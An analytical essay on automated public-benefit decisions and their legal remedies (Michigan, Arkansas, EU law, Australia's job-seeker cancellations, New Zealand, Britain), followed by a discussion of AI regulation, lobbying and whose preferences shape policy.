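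By 2023, the trial judge had refused to let the case continue as a class action, and none of the four remaining claimants had lost payments they were still receiving. The agency had accused them of fraud in earlier periods and collected the money months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that earlier cases did not clearly forbid this, and ruled for Moffett-Massey and another supervisor. Such a rule protects officials who could not have known better, but it protects them most when their procedure is new and nobody yet knows how much harm it will do.

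### What the Arkansas judge found wrong

Arkansas provides home care to disabled and elderly people through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed with tasks such as bathing and dressing. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on an assessment. People who sued said it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

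A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the department had not given people adequate notice of how it now decided their hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016). Seven people then sued in a state court, which issued a temporary order in February 2017 that protected only them. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for any of the roughly 8,800 people in the programme. A week later he again ordered it to stop, and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018).

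Griffen objected to how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the algorithm. According to the department's *Court ordered information*, its public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. He did not rule that the algorithm gave people too little care, and the department could use it again once it had adopted the rule properly.

The state also could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment. CMS, which oversees Medicaid, wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). Its concern was reasonable, since two nurses may give similar patients very different hours of care. But because of this refusal, patients who defeated one formula in court would probably face another.

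The ruling still had practical value, because proper notice lets patients and doctors object before a formula takes effect, when it is easier to change. The lawsuit also forced people to explain how the software worked. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), by Colin Lecher of The Verge, reported that this process exposed a mistake in how the software handled cerebral palsy.

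### Explanations in European law

European law gives people some rights against automated decisions by companies as well as by the state. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

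Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to leave a large gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when they decide on loans. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that only the banks made decisions. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Under that test, adding a clerk who nearly always accepts the score should not be enough to avoid Article 22, but a claimant may have trouble proving how often the clerk accepts it.

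The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a later case about what a company has to explain. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges ruled that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A copy of the algorithm would not help most people do this, so the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. For example, it might tell her that two missed payments lowered her score and that the operator would otherwise have accepted her. She could then check whether she had missed them.

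Companies often argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must then show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever trade secrets are involved. This seems a sensible compromise, and it could also work for benefit offices that worry about fraudsters gaming their criteria. But it is slow. The Austrian court referred the case in 2022 and waited three years for an answer.

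Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by also covering decisions that a human makes using AI. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess eligibility for benefits or screen job applicants, the affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

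An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it refers to high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to use before the rules that classify those systems apply. The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission proposed changes to that article in a separate bill in November 2025.

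### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Human oversight means that a person can review, override or stop an automated decision. It helps only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced managed 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even experts who could see the X-ray for themselves got it wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion.

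Michigan's figures suggest the same thing. Cases with some human involvement had a much lower error rate than those the software decided alone, but 44% of them were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, since this was not an experiment. Charette also describes a system for rating disabled American veterans, which tended to give more generous ratings than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. Veterans had little reason to appeal against a rating that was too generous, so probably only a reviewer was likely to correct it.

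Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these calls in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records.

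People may also defer to software for reasons that have little to do with computers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms. Still, an official who reviews a colleague's decision might need the same safeguards as one who reviews a software decision, such as having to record her own judgement before seeing the earlier one.

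Reviewers also need the authority to change the result. The head of the Michigan unit that collected overpaid benefits testified that she could not stop a collection. When people phoned to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free lines.

Giving officers time to review cases costs money, but perhaps less than agencies think. MiDAS decided 40,195 fraud cases by itself in about 23 months, or roughly 1,750 a month. If an officer needed two hours for each case and worked 140 hours a month, 25 officers could have reviewed them all. Difficult cases would take longer, but the agency had planned to cut more than 400 jobs. An office could also check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally giving them a case with a known mistake and counting how many find it.

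### When a ruling for one person helps everyone

Automated errors are well suited to group lawsuits because the same rule produces thousands of them. A judge who finds the rule unlawful does not have to examine every file. Deanna Amato's case helped end Robodebt, and Griffen's order covered thousands of people who had never met a lawyer. Individual rights can therefore help many more people than the few who enforce them.

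In Michigan, correction extended to a new law. After the scandal, the state forbade the agency to find fraud without human verification, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Lawsuits deserve some of the credit, but so do the federal Department of Labor, the state auditor and journalists. The agency seems to have stopped making automated fraud findings shortly before the class action began.

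The agency faced similar complaints a few years later. According to the State of Michigan's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025), more than 23,000 people say the agency wrongly asked them to repay pandemic benefits before determining whether they had protested or appealed in time. The proposed settlement averaged just over $1,400 per person. The new law governed how the agency found fraud, while this dispute was about when it could start collecting.

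Bridge Michigan reports that the agency also paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic. A court can forbid false accusations much more easily than it can make an agency check claims well.

Having to pay settlements and refunds may not deter an agency much either. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that received Michigan's penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Some of that money came from people who had cheated, but the $20 million settlement and the $20.8 million in refunds together equal only about a quarter of the fund.

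### Would AI help more people appeal?

These rights do little for people who do not exercise them. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court quoted the view that an appeal requires "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few people dependent on welfare have. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, gives the example of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died.

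A language model could explain a notice, work out the deadline, list the documents that would disprove the claim, and draft an appeal. It could not help someone who never saw the notice, or produce payslips that no longer exist. Models have also invented court cases, and judges have reprimanded lawyers who relied on them. A claimant without a lawyer would be less likely to spot such a mistake.

If 5% of the people in Michigan's review had appealed, and everyone with a good case had won, appeals would have corrected about 2,200 of the 44,000 false findings. If AI had raised the share who appealed to 40%, appeals would have corrected 17,600 but still left 26,400 people with a false finding. A tribunal able to hear 3,000 cases a year would need about one year to hear the appeals at the 5% rate and more than eight years at the 40% rate.

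The additional appeals might still do some good before the tribunal decided them. Lawyers began investigating MiDAS because they noticed a surge in appeals, and AI could make such a surge come sooner. More appeals would also make false accusations more expensive for an office that has to answer each appeal, unless it used AI to write the answers.

Governments might also use AI as a reason to offer fewer hearings. The justices in *Goldberg* required oral hearings partly because most welfare recipients could not write effectively or get professional help. An official could now argue that a free chatbot solves that problem. But the justices also wanted claimants to be able to respond to whatever seemed to concern the decision-maker, and they thought written statements were a poor way to judge whether someone was telling the truth, which is even harder to judge when software wrote the statement.

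## Whether a parliament's decisions reach automated systems

A court usually hears about a bad rule after it has harmed someone, but a parliament can change the rule for everybody before anyone sues. Officials still have to turn the new wording into instructions for staff and into code, and in Australia they failed to do that for more than two years.

### Control as a loop

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heater on or off, and measures again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies this feedback loop to companies, governments and societies as well as machines. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a parliament is not in control if its laws have no effect, even if it can pass any law it likes.

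For an automated benefit, parliament sets a goal, an agency writes the procedures and code, someone measures what happens to claimants, and parliament or the agency corrects what went wrong. Until the correction, the harm continues. If a faulty system harms *r* people a month, then roughly:

people harmed = *r* × (months until someone notices + months from noticing to stopping)

Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week. A parliament that reviewed such a scheme once a year could find that more than a million notices had gone out since its last review. Chin and colleagues think a democracy whose elections are too far apart has a problem similar to that of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.

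Chin and colleagues quote two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who think political systems behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines, and that outsiders can disturb them but never control them. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives the two propose, such as observing a system and shaping the conditions it works in, look a lot like control. That reply is good enough for a parliament, which needs to find out whether a law had its intended effect but doesn't need to direct every official. But Watson and Brezovec are right that the parts of a government have goals of their own. A department's main goal may be to keep a complicated computer system running as it is.

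### Why a controller needs enough responses

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Suppose that a benefit claimant misses an appointment:

| What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| She had no reason and has done this many times | Cancel her payment |
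| She came later the same day | Warn her and keep paying |
| She was ill | Excuse her |
| No bus runs to the office | Arrange phone appointments |

An office that can only cancel or excuse will handle at most two of these situations properly. If there are *D* kinds of situation that each need their own response, and the office has *R* responses, it will get at least *D* − *R* kinds wrong. Faster computers help only if they give the office another response. One response can be right for thousands of claimants, so the office doesn't need a separate one for each.

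Parliament can respond in very few ways itself, and it cannot pass a statute about each bus timetable, so it gives officials discretion. A law under which an official "may" cancel a payment allows her at least two responses, whereas "must" would allow only one.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). For example, a powerful heater set never to run above half power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. Similarly, Australian officials came to do less than the discretion parliament had given them allowed.

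### Australia's job-seeker payments

Unemployed Australians generally have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks to keep their benefits. Since 2018 the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs largely on one big computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides the penalties. Private employment companies deal with most job seekers and record many of the cases where someone fails to meet a requirement.

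A person who fails a duty without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, and a check on whether the duties were suitable, she enters the "Penalty Zone". There she loses one week's payment for her first failure and two weeks' payment for her second. After a third, her payment is cancelled, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at that point unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

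The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had not changed their software or working procedures to match the change in the law. An official at Services Australia still looked at each of these cases, but only to investigate whether the person had an excuse, as before the change. If the official recorded no excuse, the software immediately cancelled the person's payment.

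DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) gives the total as 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. (Some text copies of the Ombudsman's report seem to put it at 9,642 people, because a footnote number runs into the figure.)

That is about 36 cancellations a month, or fewer than two per working day. Robodebt saved money by keeping staff out of hundreds of thousands of cases, but here the agencies could easily have spent an extra half hour on each cancellation.

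### Where the loop broke

The first failure was between the law and the code, a year before the law took effect. DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill in April 2021. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia seems to have raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

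DEWR's policy staff knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

The unchanged software conflicted with the statute but was consistent with part of what parliament had been told. DEWR had the amendment drafted, and the explanatory memorandum told members of parliament both that officials would gain the flexibility not to cancel a payment and that nobody expected processes to change. The Ombudsman relied on the words of the statute, which is surely right, since claimants and courts have to rely on them. But a member who had read the memorandum had little reason to ask later whether the software had changed.

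Routine checks didn't find the problem either. DEWR tested whether new versions of the software followed its business rules, and Services Australia checked whether decisions followed law and policy. Both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so an unlawful cancellation would probably have passed their checks. In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else.

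DEWR then took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it. The department received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. It took about 17 months for anyone to notice the problem and almost 10 more for the cancellations to stop. If cancellations ran at the average monthly rate, around 350 of the 985 came after DEWR learned of the risk, and about 130 after it received the draft advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought it had enough information to act once it had the March draft. In his view, the department had passed the risk of being wrong on to job seekers.

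The stop was also incomplete, because another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a related rule that DEWR did not pause until late September. DEWR made no public announcement in July and did not brief the Ombudsman until the end of November.

The same Act also required DEWR's secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias, but set no deadline. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it so that it would fit the government-wide rules on automated decisions planned after Robodebt. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. In its *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*, DEWR invites comments on a draft and aims for the framework to start in 2027, five years after parliament required it.

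### Repayment and restart

By 1 December 2025, DEWR and Services Australia had repaid 604 of the 964 people a total of $872,963.80, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That averages $1,445 each, or about four weeks of the basic benefit at the lowest rate. People who wanted compensation for further losses, such as a late fee on the rent or an eviction, had to find old records to prove them. The Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable when the agency had made the mistake.

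First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled but 16% of the people using the employment service. More of them may have reached the last step because of where they lived, what the employment companies recorded, or which duties they had, so the gap does not show that the software treated them differently once they got there. The Ombudsman also reported that officials often overturned the companies' decisions, so some of the unfairness probably arose well before the cancellation.

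The problem may affect far more than 964 people. Under another provision, people lost their benefits if they failed to meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks of a suspension. The Ombudsman did not investigate these cancellations, but he noted concerns about them and cited an analysis in The Guardian, according to which more than 300,000 Australians had had payments cancelled illegally.

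Repairs have been slow and expensive. The government set aside $44 million to fix known faults, mostly for human decision-makers (The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026)). DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, told senators that some parts would take longer because they needed new procedures and training as well as software changes, Shepparton News reported. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* reports that DEWR planned to bring back some penalties from 26 October 2026, including cancellations for missing the reconnection deadline. The Greens oppose the whole scheme, but its supporters should also want to know how DEWR has tested those cancellations against the law.

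### New Zealand: a parliament without a count

The New Zealand government rushed a change to benefit law through parliament in 2025. Some beneficiaries now have to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development uses automated decision-making for tasks such as notifying them. The ministry expected most people to reply online, but many sent paper forms. Staff fell behind, and some people who had replied lost their payments.

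Automation had made it easy to send letters but had done much less to help staff process the replies. Suppose that 1,000 forms arrive each week and staff can process 800. The backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 3,200 after 16 weeks, so a new form has to wait four weeks. If the system suspends payments when nobody has processed a form within four weeks, people who did everything right begin to lose their income.

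In August 2026, a Green member of parliament asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon whether he was confident that the reviews and automated decisions had not wrongly cancelled any main benefits because of delays or errors. Luxon said yes. Another Green member asked the social development minister, Louise Upston, whether any main benefits had been wrongly cut, and she said no. Later in the same exchange, the member asked whether the delays had caused any cuts, and she answered "Possibly". The public broadcaster RNZ then reported that benefits had stopped. The ministry apologised and paid people back, but it could not say how many people had gone without money or for how long, because the information was in individual files (Otago Daily Times).

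The ministers may have believed their answers, but without a count they had no good basis for saying no. A useful count might need only two dates for each person: the day her form arrived and the day her payment stopped. Any case where the payment stopped after the form arrived would need urgent checking.

A separate mistake in the same reform was in the law itself. The legislation wrongly applied the new requirement to a winter energy payment, so thousands of pensioners missed that payment. Officials seem to have followed the law as parliament wrote it.

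### Britain: figures that do not force a change

Britain's Parliament gets far better information. An independent auditor examines the accounts of DWP, the benefits department, each year, and the Public Accounts Committee questions its officials in public. The committee's 2026 work on carer's allowance covers the 26,000 carers whom DWP wrongly recorded as overpaid. DWP will have to review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected, which should take around two years. If the figure of 26,000 is right, about one in eight of those cases will turn out to be wrong.

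The committee blamed flawed guidance and a lack of coordinated leadership, not software. The case is still relevant to automation because a program built on that guidance would have made the same mistake and probably made it faster.

DWP's accounts also show that good measurement is not enough. Auditors have qualified the accounts, or declined to approve them fully, for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error. In 2024–25 officials' mistakes led to £1 billion in overpayments, up from £0.8 billion, and to more underpayments as well. The committee complained that DWP had worked on the causes of claimants' mistakes but not of its own.

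The committee can summon officials and criticise them publicly, but it cannot order DWP to rewrite its guidance or repay a carer, as ministers or the full parliament could. The embarrassment often produces a result anyway. DWP's top official apologised, and the department promised to put the carers' cases right. The committee now wants an annual report on how often DWP uses its new powers to get information from banks and take money from people's accounts, and with what effect. That would let it notice a problem earlier than it did with the carers.

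### Rules for AI developers

Laws on AI companies can fail at the same points as laws on benefits. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

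The Commission can both obtain information and compel a change, but doing so quickly is harder. Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, it opened its first investigations in March 2024 and issued its first fines in April 2025. At that pace, even a case opened on the first day of the new powers would not lead to a fine before September 2027, so few penalties, if any, are likely by December 2026. If a developer released a new model every four months, it would release three more during such a case. The Commission will therefore depend heavily on companies cooperating before it has to punish them.

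Another limit is that these powers apply to a model's developer, and a benefit office can misuse a lawful model. They also would not have helped the Australian job seekers whose payments stopped because of ordinary software.

Illinois's law on AI developers, SB 315, relies on audits. An outside auditor can give the state information it would otherwise have to get from the company. How much control this gives Illinois depends on who chooses the auditor, how much of the system the auditor can examine, and whether state officials see the full findings. Somebody must also be able to act on a bad report. Auditors have qualified the accounts of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for 37 years, which suggests that audits may change little when nobody has to act on them.

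The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is the weakest of these arrangements. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Congress did not set the accord's goals, and because it is voluntary, regulators and courts cannot enforce it. A company can also leave when its promises become expensive, which is when the public needs them most. The accord could still do some good, since a company that has hired auditors will find it harder to claim it did not know what they found.

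### Which remedies have worked

Several governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. A register can help outsiders find a system, but its entries will contain any mistakes their writers have made about the law. In 2022, DEWR would presumably have described its cancellations as lawful. A more useful entry would have named the section of the law and stated that payments stopped as soon as an official recorded a failure. A welfare lawyer could then have quickly compared that description with the word "may" in that section.

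At least some evidence supports publishing results. On 28 November 2024, DEWR mentioned in its quarterly statistics that some cancellations might have been incorrect. Within a week the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, called for the whole framework to stop, and it then took its concerns to the Ombudsman. DEWR had already briefed his office, so the statistics did not start his inquiry, but they seem to have led to public pressure.

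Testing a system before use takes little effort. In Australia, testers could have invented a single claimant who had no excuse but had come to the office later that day. If they had tried to keep her payment going, they would have found that the software had no way to do it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends running tests derived from the law after every modification. A test protects people only if the office then uses the system it tested. HMRC's child benefit pilot included a check of tax records before staff contacted families, but HMRC dropped that check for the rollout.

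An independent audit found more than routine checks had. The Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the framework and gave it access to the code. In June 2025, Deloitte concluded that nobody could give assurance about the system's decisions. It found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law, and that repeated changes had made the system unstable. By then the system had been running for seven years. An audit in the first year, and another after each major change in the law, would have protected more people.

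Tying code to the text of the law might have caught the change from "must" to "may" automatically. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko (2021) developed Catala, a programming language in which programmers write each piece of code next to the legal provision it implements. When they used it for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software. This is evidence that the method can find errors, but it comes from one set of rules that mostly involves calculation. Where the law gives officials discretion, as "may" does, the right code stops and prompts an official to decide. The method also cannot correct parliament's own mistakes, so code written this way would still have withheld New Zealand's winter energy payments.

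A language model could do part of this work for older systems by reading each amendment and listing the code that might need to change. Agencies could test this now on past amendments whose effects they already know. The model would have to find nearly all the affected code without producing so many false alarms that staff stopped reading them.

In-house technical staff have the longest record in the Australian case, and it is mixed. DEWR's own checks uncovered several faults that had led to wrong penalties, affecting 1,326 people. DEWR repaid about 1,280 of them a total of roughly $1.23 million. But its IT staff had noticed the first fault in April 2020, and the department misjudged it because job seekers' duties were on hold during the pandemic. DEWR did not recognise that people had lost money until July 2023. Its repair then created a new fault, which affected 73 people. Staff did not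 find the new fault until February 2024 and fixed it in April.

These employees were good at finding code that broke the department's rules, but they could not easily notice that a rule no longer matched the law, because the lawyers who read the law did not know what the code did. The official at Services Australia who asked about the missing "must" in April 2021 needed a colleague who could open the software and show what happened after someone recorded a failure.

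## Whose demands the law answers

Australia's employment department failed to carry out a law that parliament had passed, but many popular demands never become law. In an exit poll for the November 2026 US elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

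The new Congress may do so, but its members also listen to companies and rich people, who can influence them without winning votes.

### Why five companies can outweigh 130 million households

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a new rule would save 130 million households $10 each and cost five companies $200 million each. The households would gain $1.3 billion, which is more than the $1 billion the companies would lose. But a household or company has a financial reason to campaign only when

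*q* × *B* > *c*

where *q* is how much its effort changes the chance that the rule passes, *B* is what it stands to gain or lose, and *c* is what the effort costs. If $20 million of lobbying lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, it saves a company an expected $40 million. A household that gives $1 would have to raise the chance by more than 10 points to come out ahead, and no single dollar does that. It also gets its $10 whether or not it gives anything, so it can leave the effort to others.

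Each company is also tempted to leave the lobbying to its rivals, since it benefits from their efforts. But with only five companies, one may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

Olson's logic sometimes works against companies. People who live next to a planned data centre are a small group with a lot at stake, and once somebody has put the question on a ballot, voting takes them almost no effort. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November.

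### Donations, expertise and the threat to leave

Donors can help elect candidates who agree with them and frighten those who don't. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the AI industry's approach back to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who opposed the industry and rewarded possible allies in both parties. Legislators who fear such a campaign may drop a bill before anyone spends money against them, so spending figures can understate its effect.

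Governments also depend on technology that a few companies control. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that companies that own the leading models and the computing infrastructure can turn market power into power over the rules. He is especially worried about Europe, which leads in regulating digital markets but depends heavily on outside suppliers for AI. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser quoted in Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), says governments buy security and surveillance tools from these companies, so they are reluctant to let the public see how the tools work.

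A lawsuit in Mississippi may be an example. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups accuse Elon Musk's company xAI of running dozens of gas turbines for a data centre without a permit. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case, calling the data centre "critical to the economy" and to the military. The department also argued that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary. Musk was the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the government's need for the data centre mattered. Being needed does not always protect a supplier, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic while using its model Claude on classified networks.

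In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that governments rely on private companies for jobs and growth. If a law makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. This happens even if nobody intends it as a punishment. Politicians expect it and avoid many reforms before any company complains, so business can influence the law without donors or lobbyists.

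Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, seems to have had a similar worry in 2024 when he signed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle* reports that he signed it reluctantly and was concerned about alienating technology companies. More recently, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that conflicting state rules could lead some services to leave a state altogether (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

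Whether a company's threat to leave a state is believable depends on what the law regulates. Suppose a California rule costs a company $50 million a year, and moving its offices out of the state would cost $100 million once. If the rule applies only to work done in California, moving pays for itself in two years. If it applies to anything the company sells to Californians, the company can avoid the rule only by giving up those customers. A company that earns $500 million a year from them will probably keep selling there and pay the $50 million.

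Lindblom's theory can be made to fit any outcome. If a reform fails, its defenders can say that fear of losing investment stopped the reform, and if one passes, they can say it didn't matter much to business. The theory is more useful as a prediction that laws will be weakest where investment can most easily go elsewhere.

### What happened to 1,779 proposals

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure whose preferences count. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also worked out which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries were for or against the change. Then they checked whether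 the government made the change within four years.

Their main test put all three into one equation:

chance of adoption = *a* + *b*₁ × average citizens' support + *b*₂ × affluent citizens' support + *b*₃ × interest groups' support

Each *b* measures how much one group's support matters when the other two groups' support stays the same. The estimates were 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens alone, the estimate was 0.64. So average citizens often got what they wanted, but on this reading mainly because richer people or organised groups wanted it too.

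Even affluent people often failed to get the changes they wanted. When four in five of them favoured a change, the government adopted it about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when only one in five did. "Affluent" here means a household income of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Few people at that level could finance a super PAC, and surveys include too few billionaires to measure their preferences separately.

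The most damaging criticism is that the two income groups mostly agreed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 questions, or 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. This narrow margin is far from the "oligarchy" that many newspapers had read into the original study.

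The findings are compatible, because Gilens and Page's equation also uses differences in the level of support. If 55% of average citizens and 85% of affluent ones favour a change, Branham and colleagues count that as agreement, while the equation uses the 30-point difference. But the two groups' opinions move so closely together that their effects are hard to separate, and a small error in measuring either one matters a lot. The three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

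Gilens has replied that people who get their way only when the rich agree with them have "democracy by coincidence". Whether that is a serious problem depends on how often the two groups' interests differ. Those interests might differ more if AI raised shareholders' income while reducing the pay of people who live on their wages.

Research on other countries has found similar inequality. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared hundreds of German survey questions from 1980 to 2013 with later policy, and found that policy followed the views of people in higher-status occupations more closely. Other researchers have found a bias towards affluent citizens in the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Private campaign money plays a much smaller part in these countries than in the United States, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Limiting donations would probably help but would not remove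 the bias. Poorer people also vote less often, and few members of parliament have been poor.

### The AI industry's first big election

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Both got much of their money from people in the technology industry:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
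| Donors include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit. Stan cites a tracker that puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The two sources probably don't count the same spending, since Leading the Future also spent money on a governor's race.

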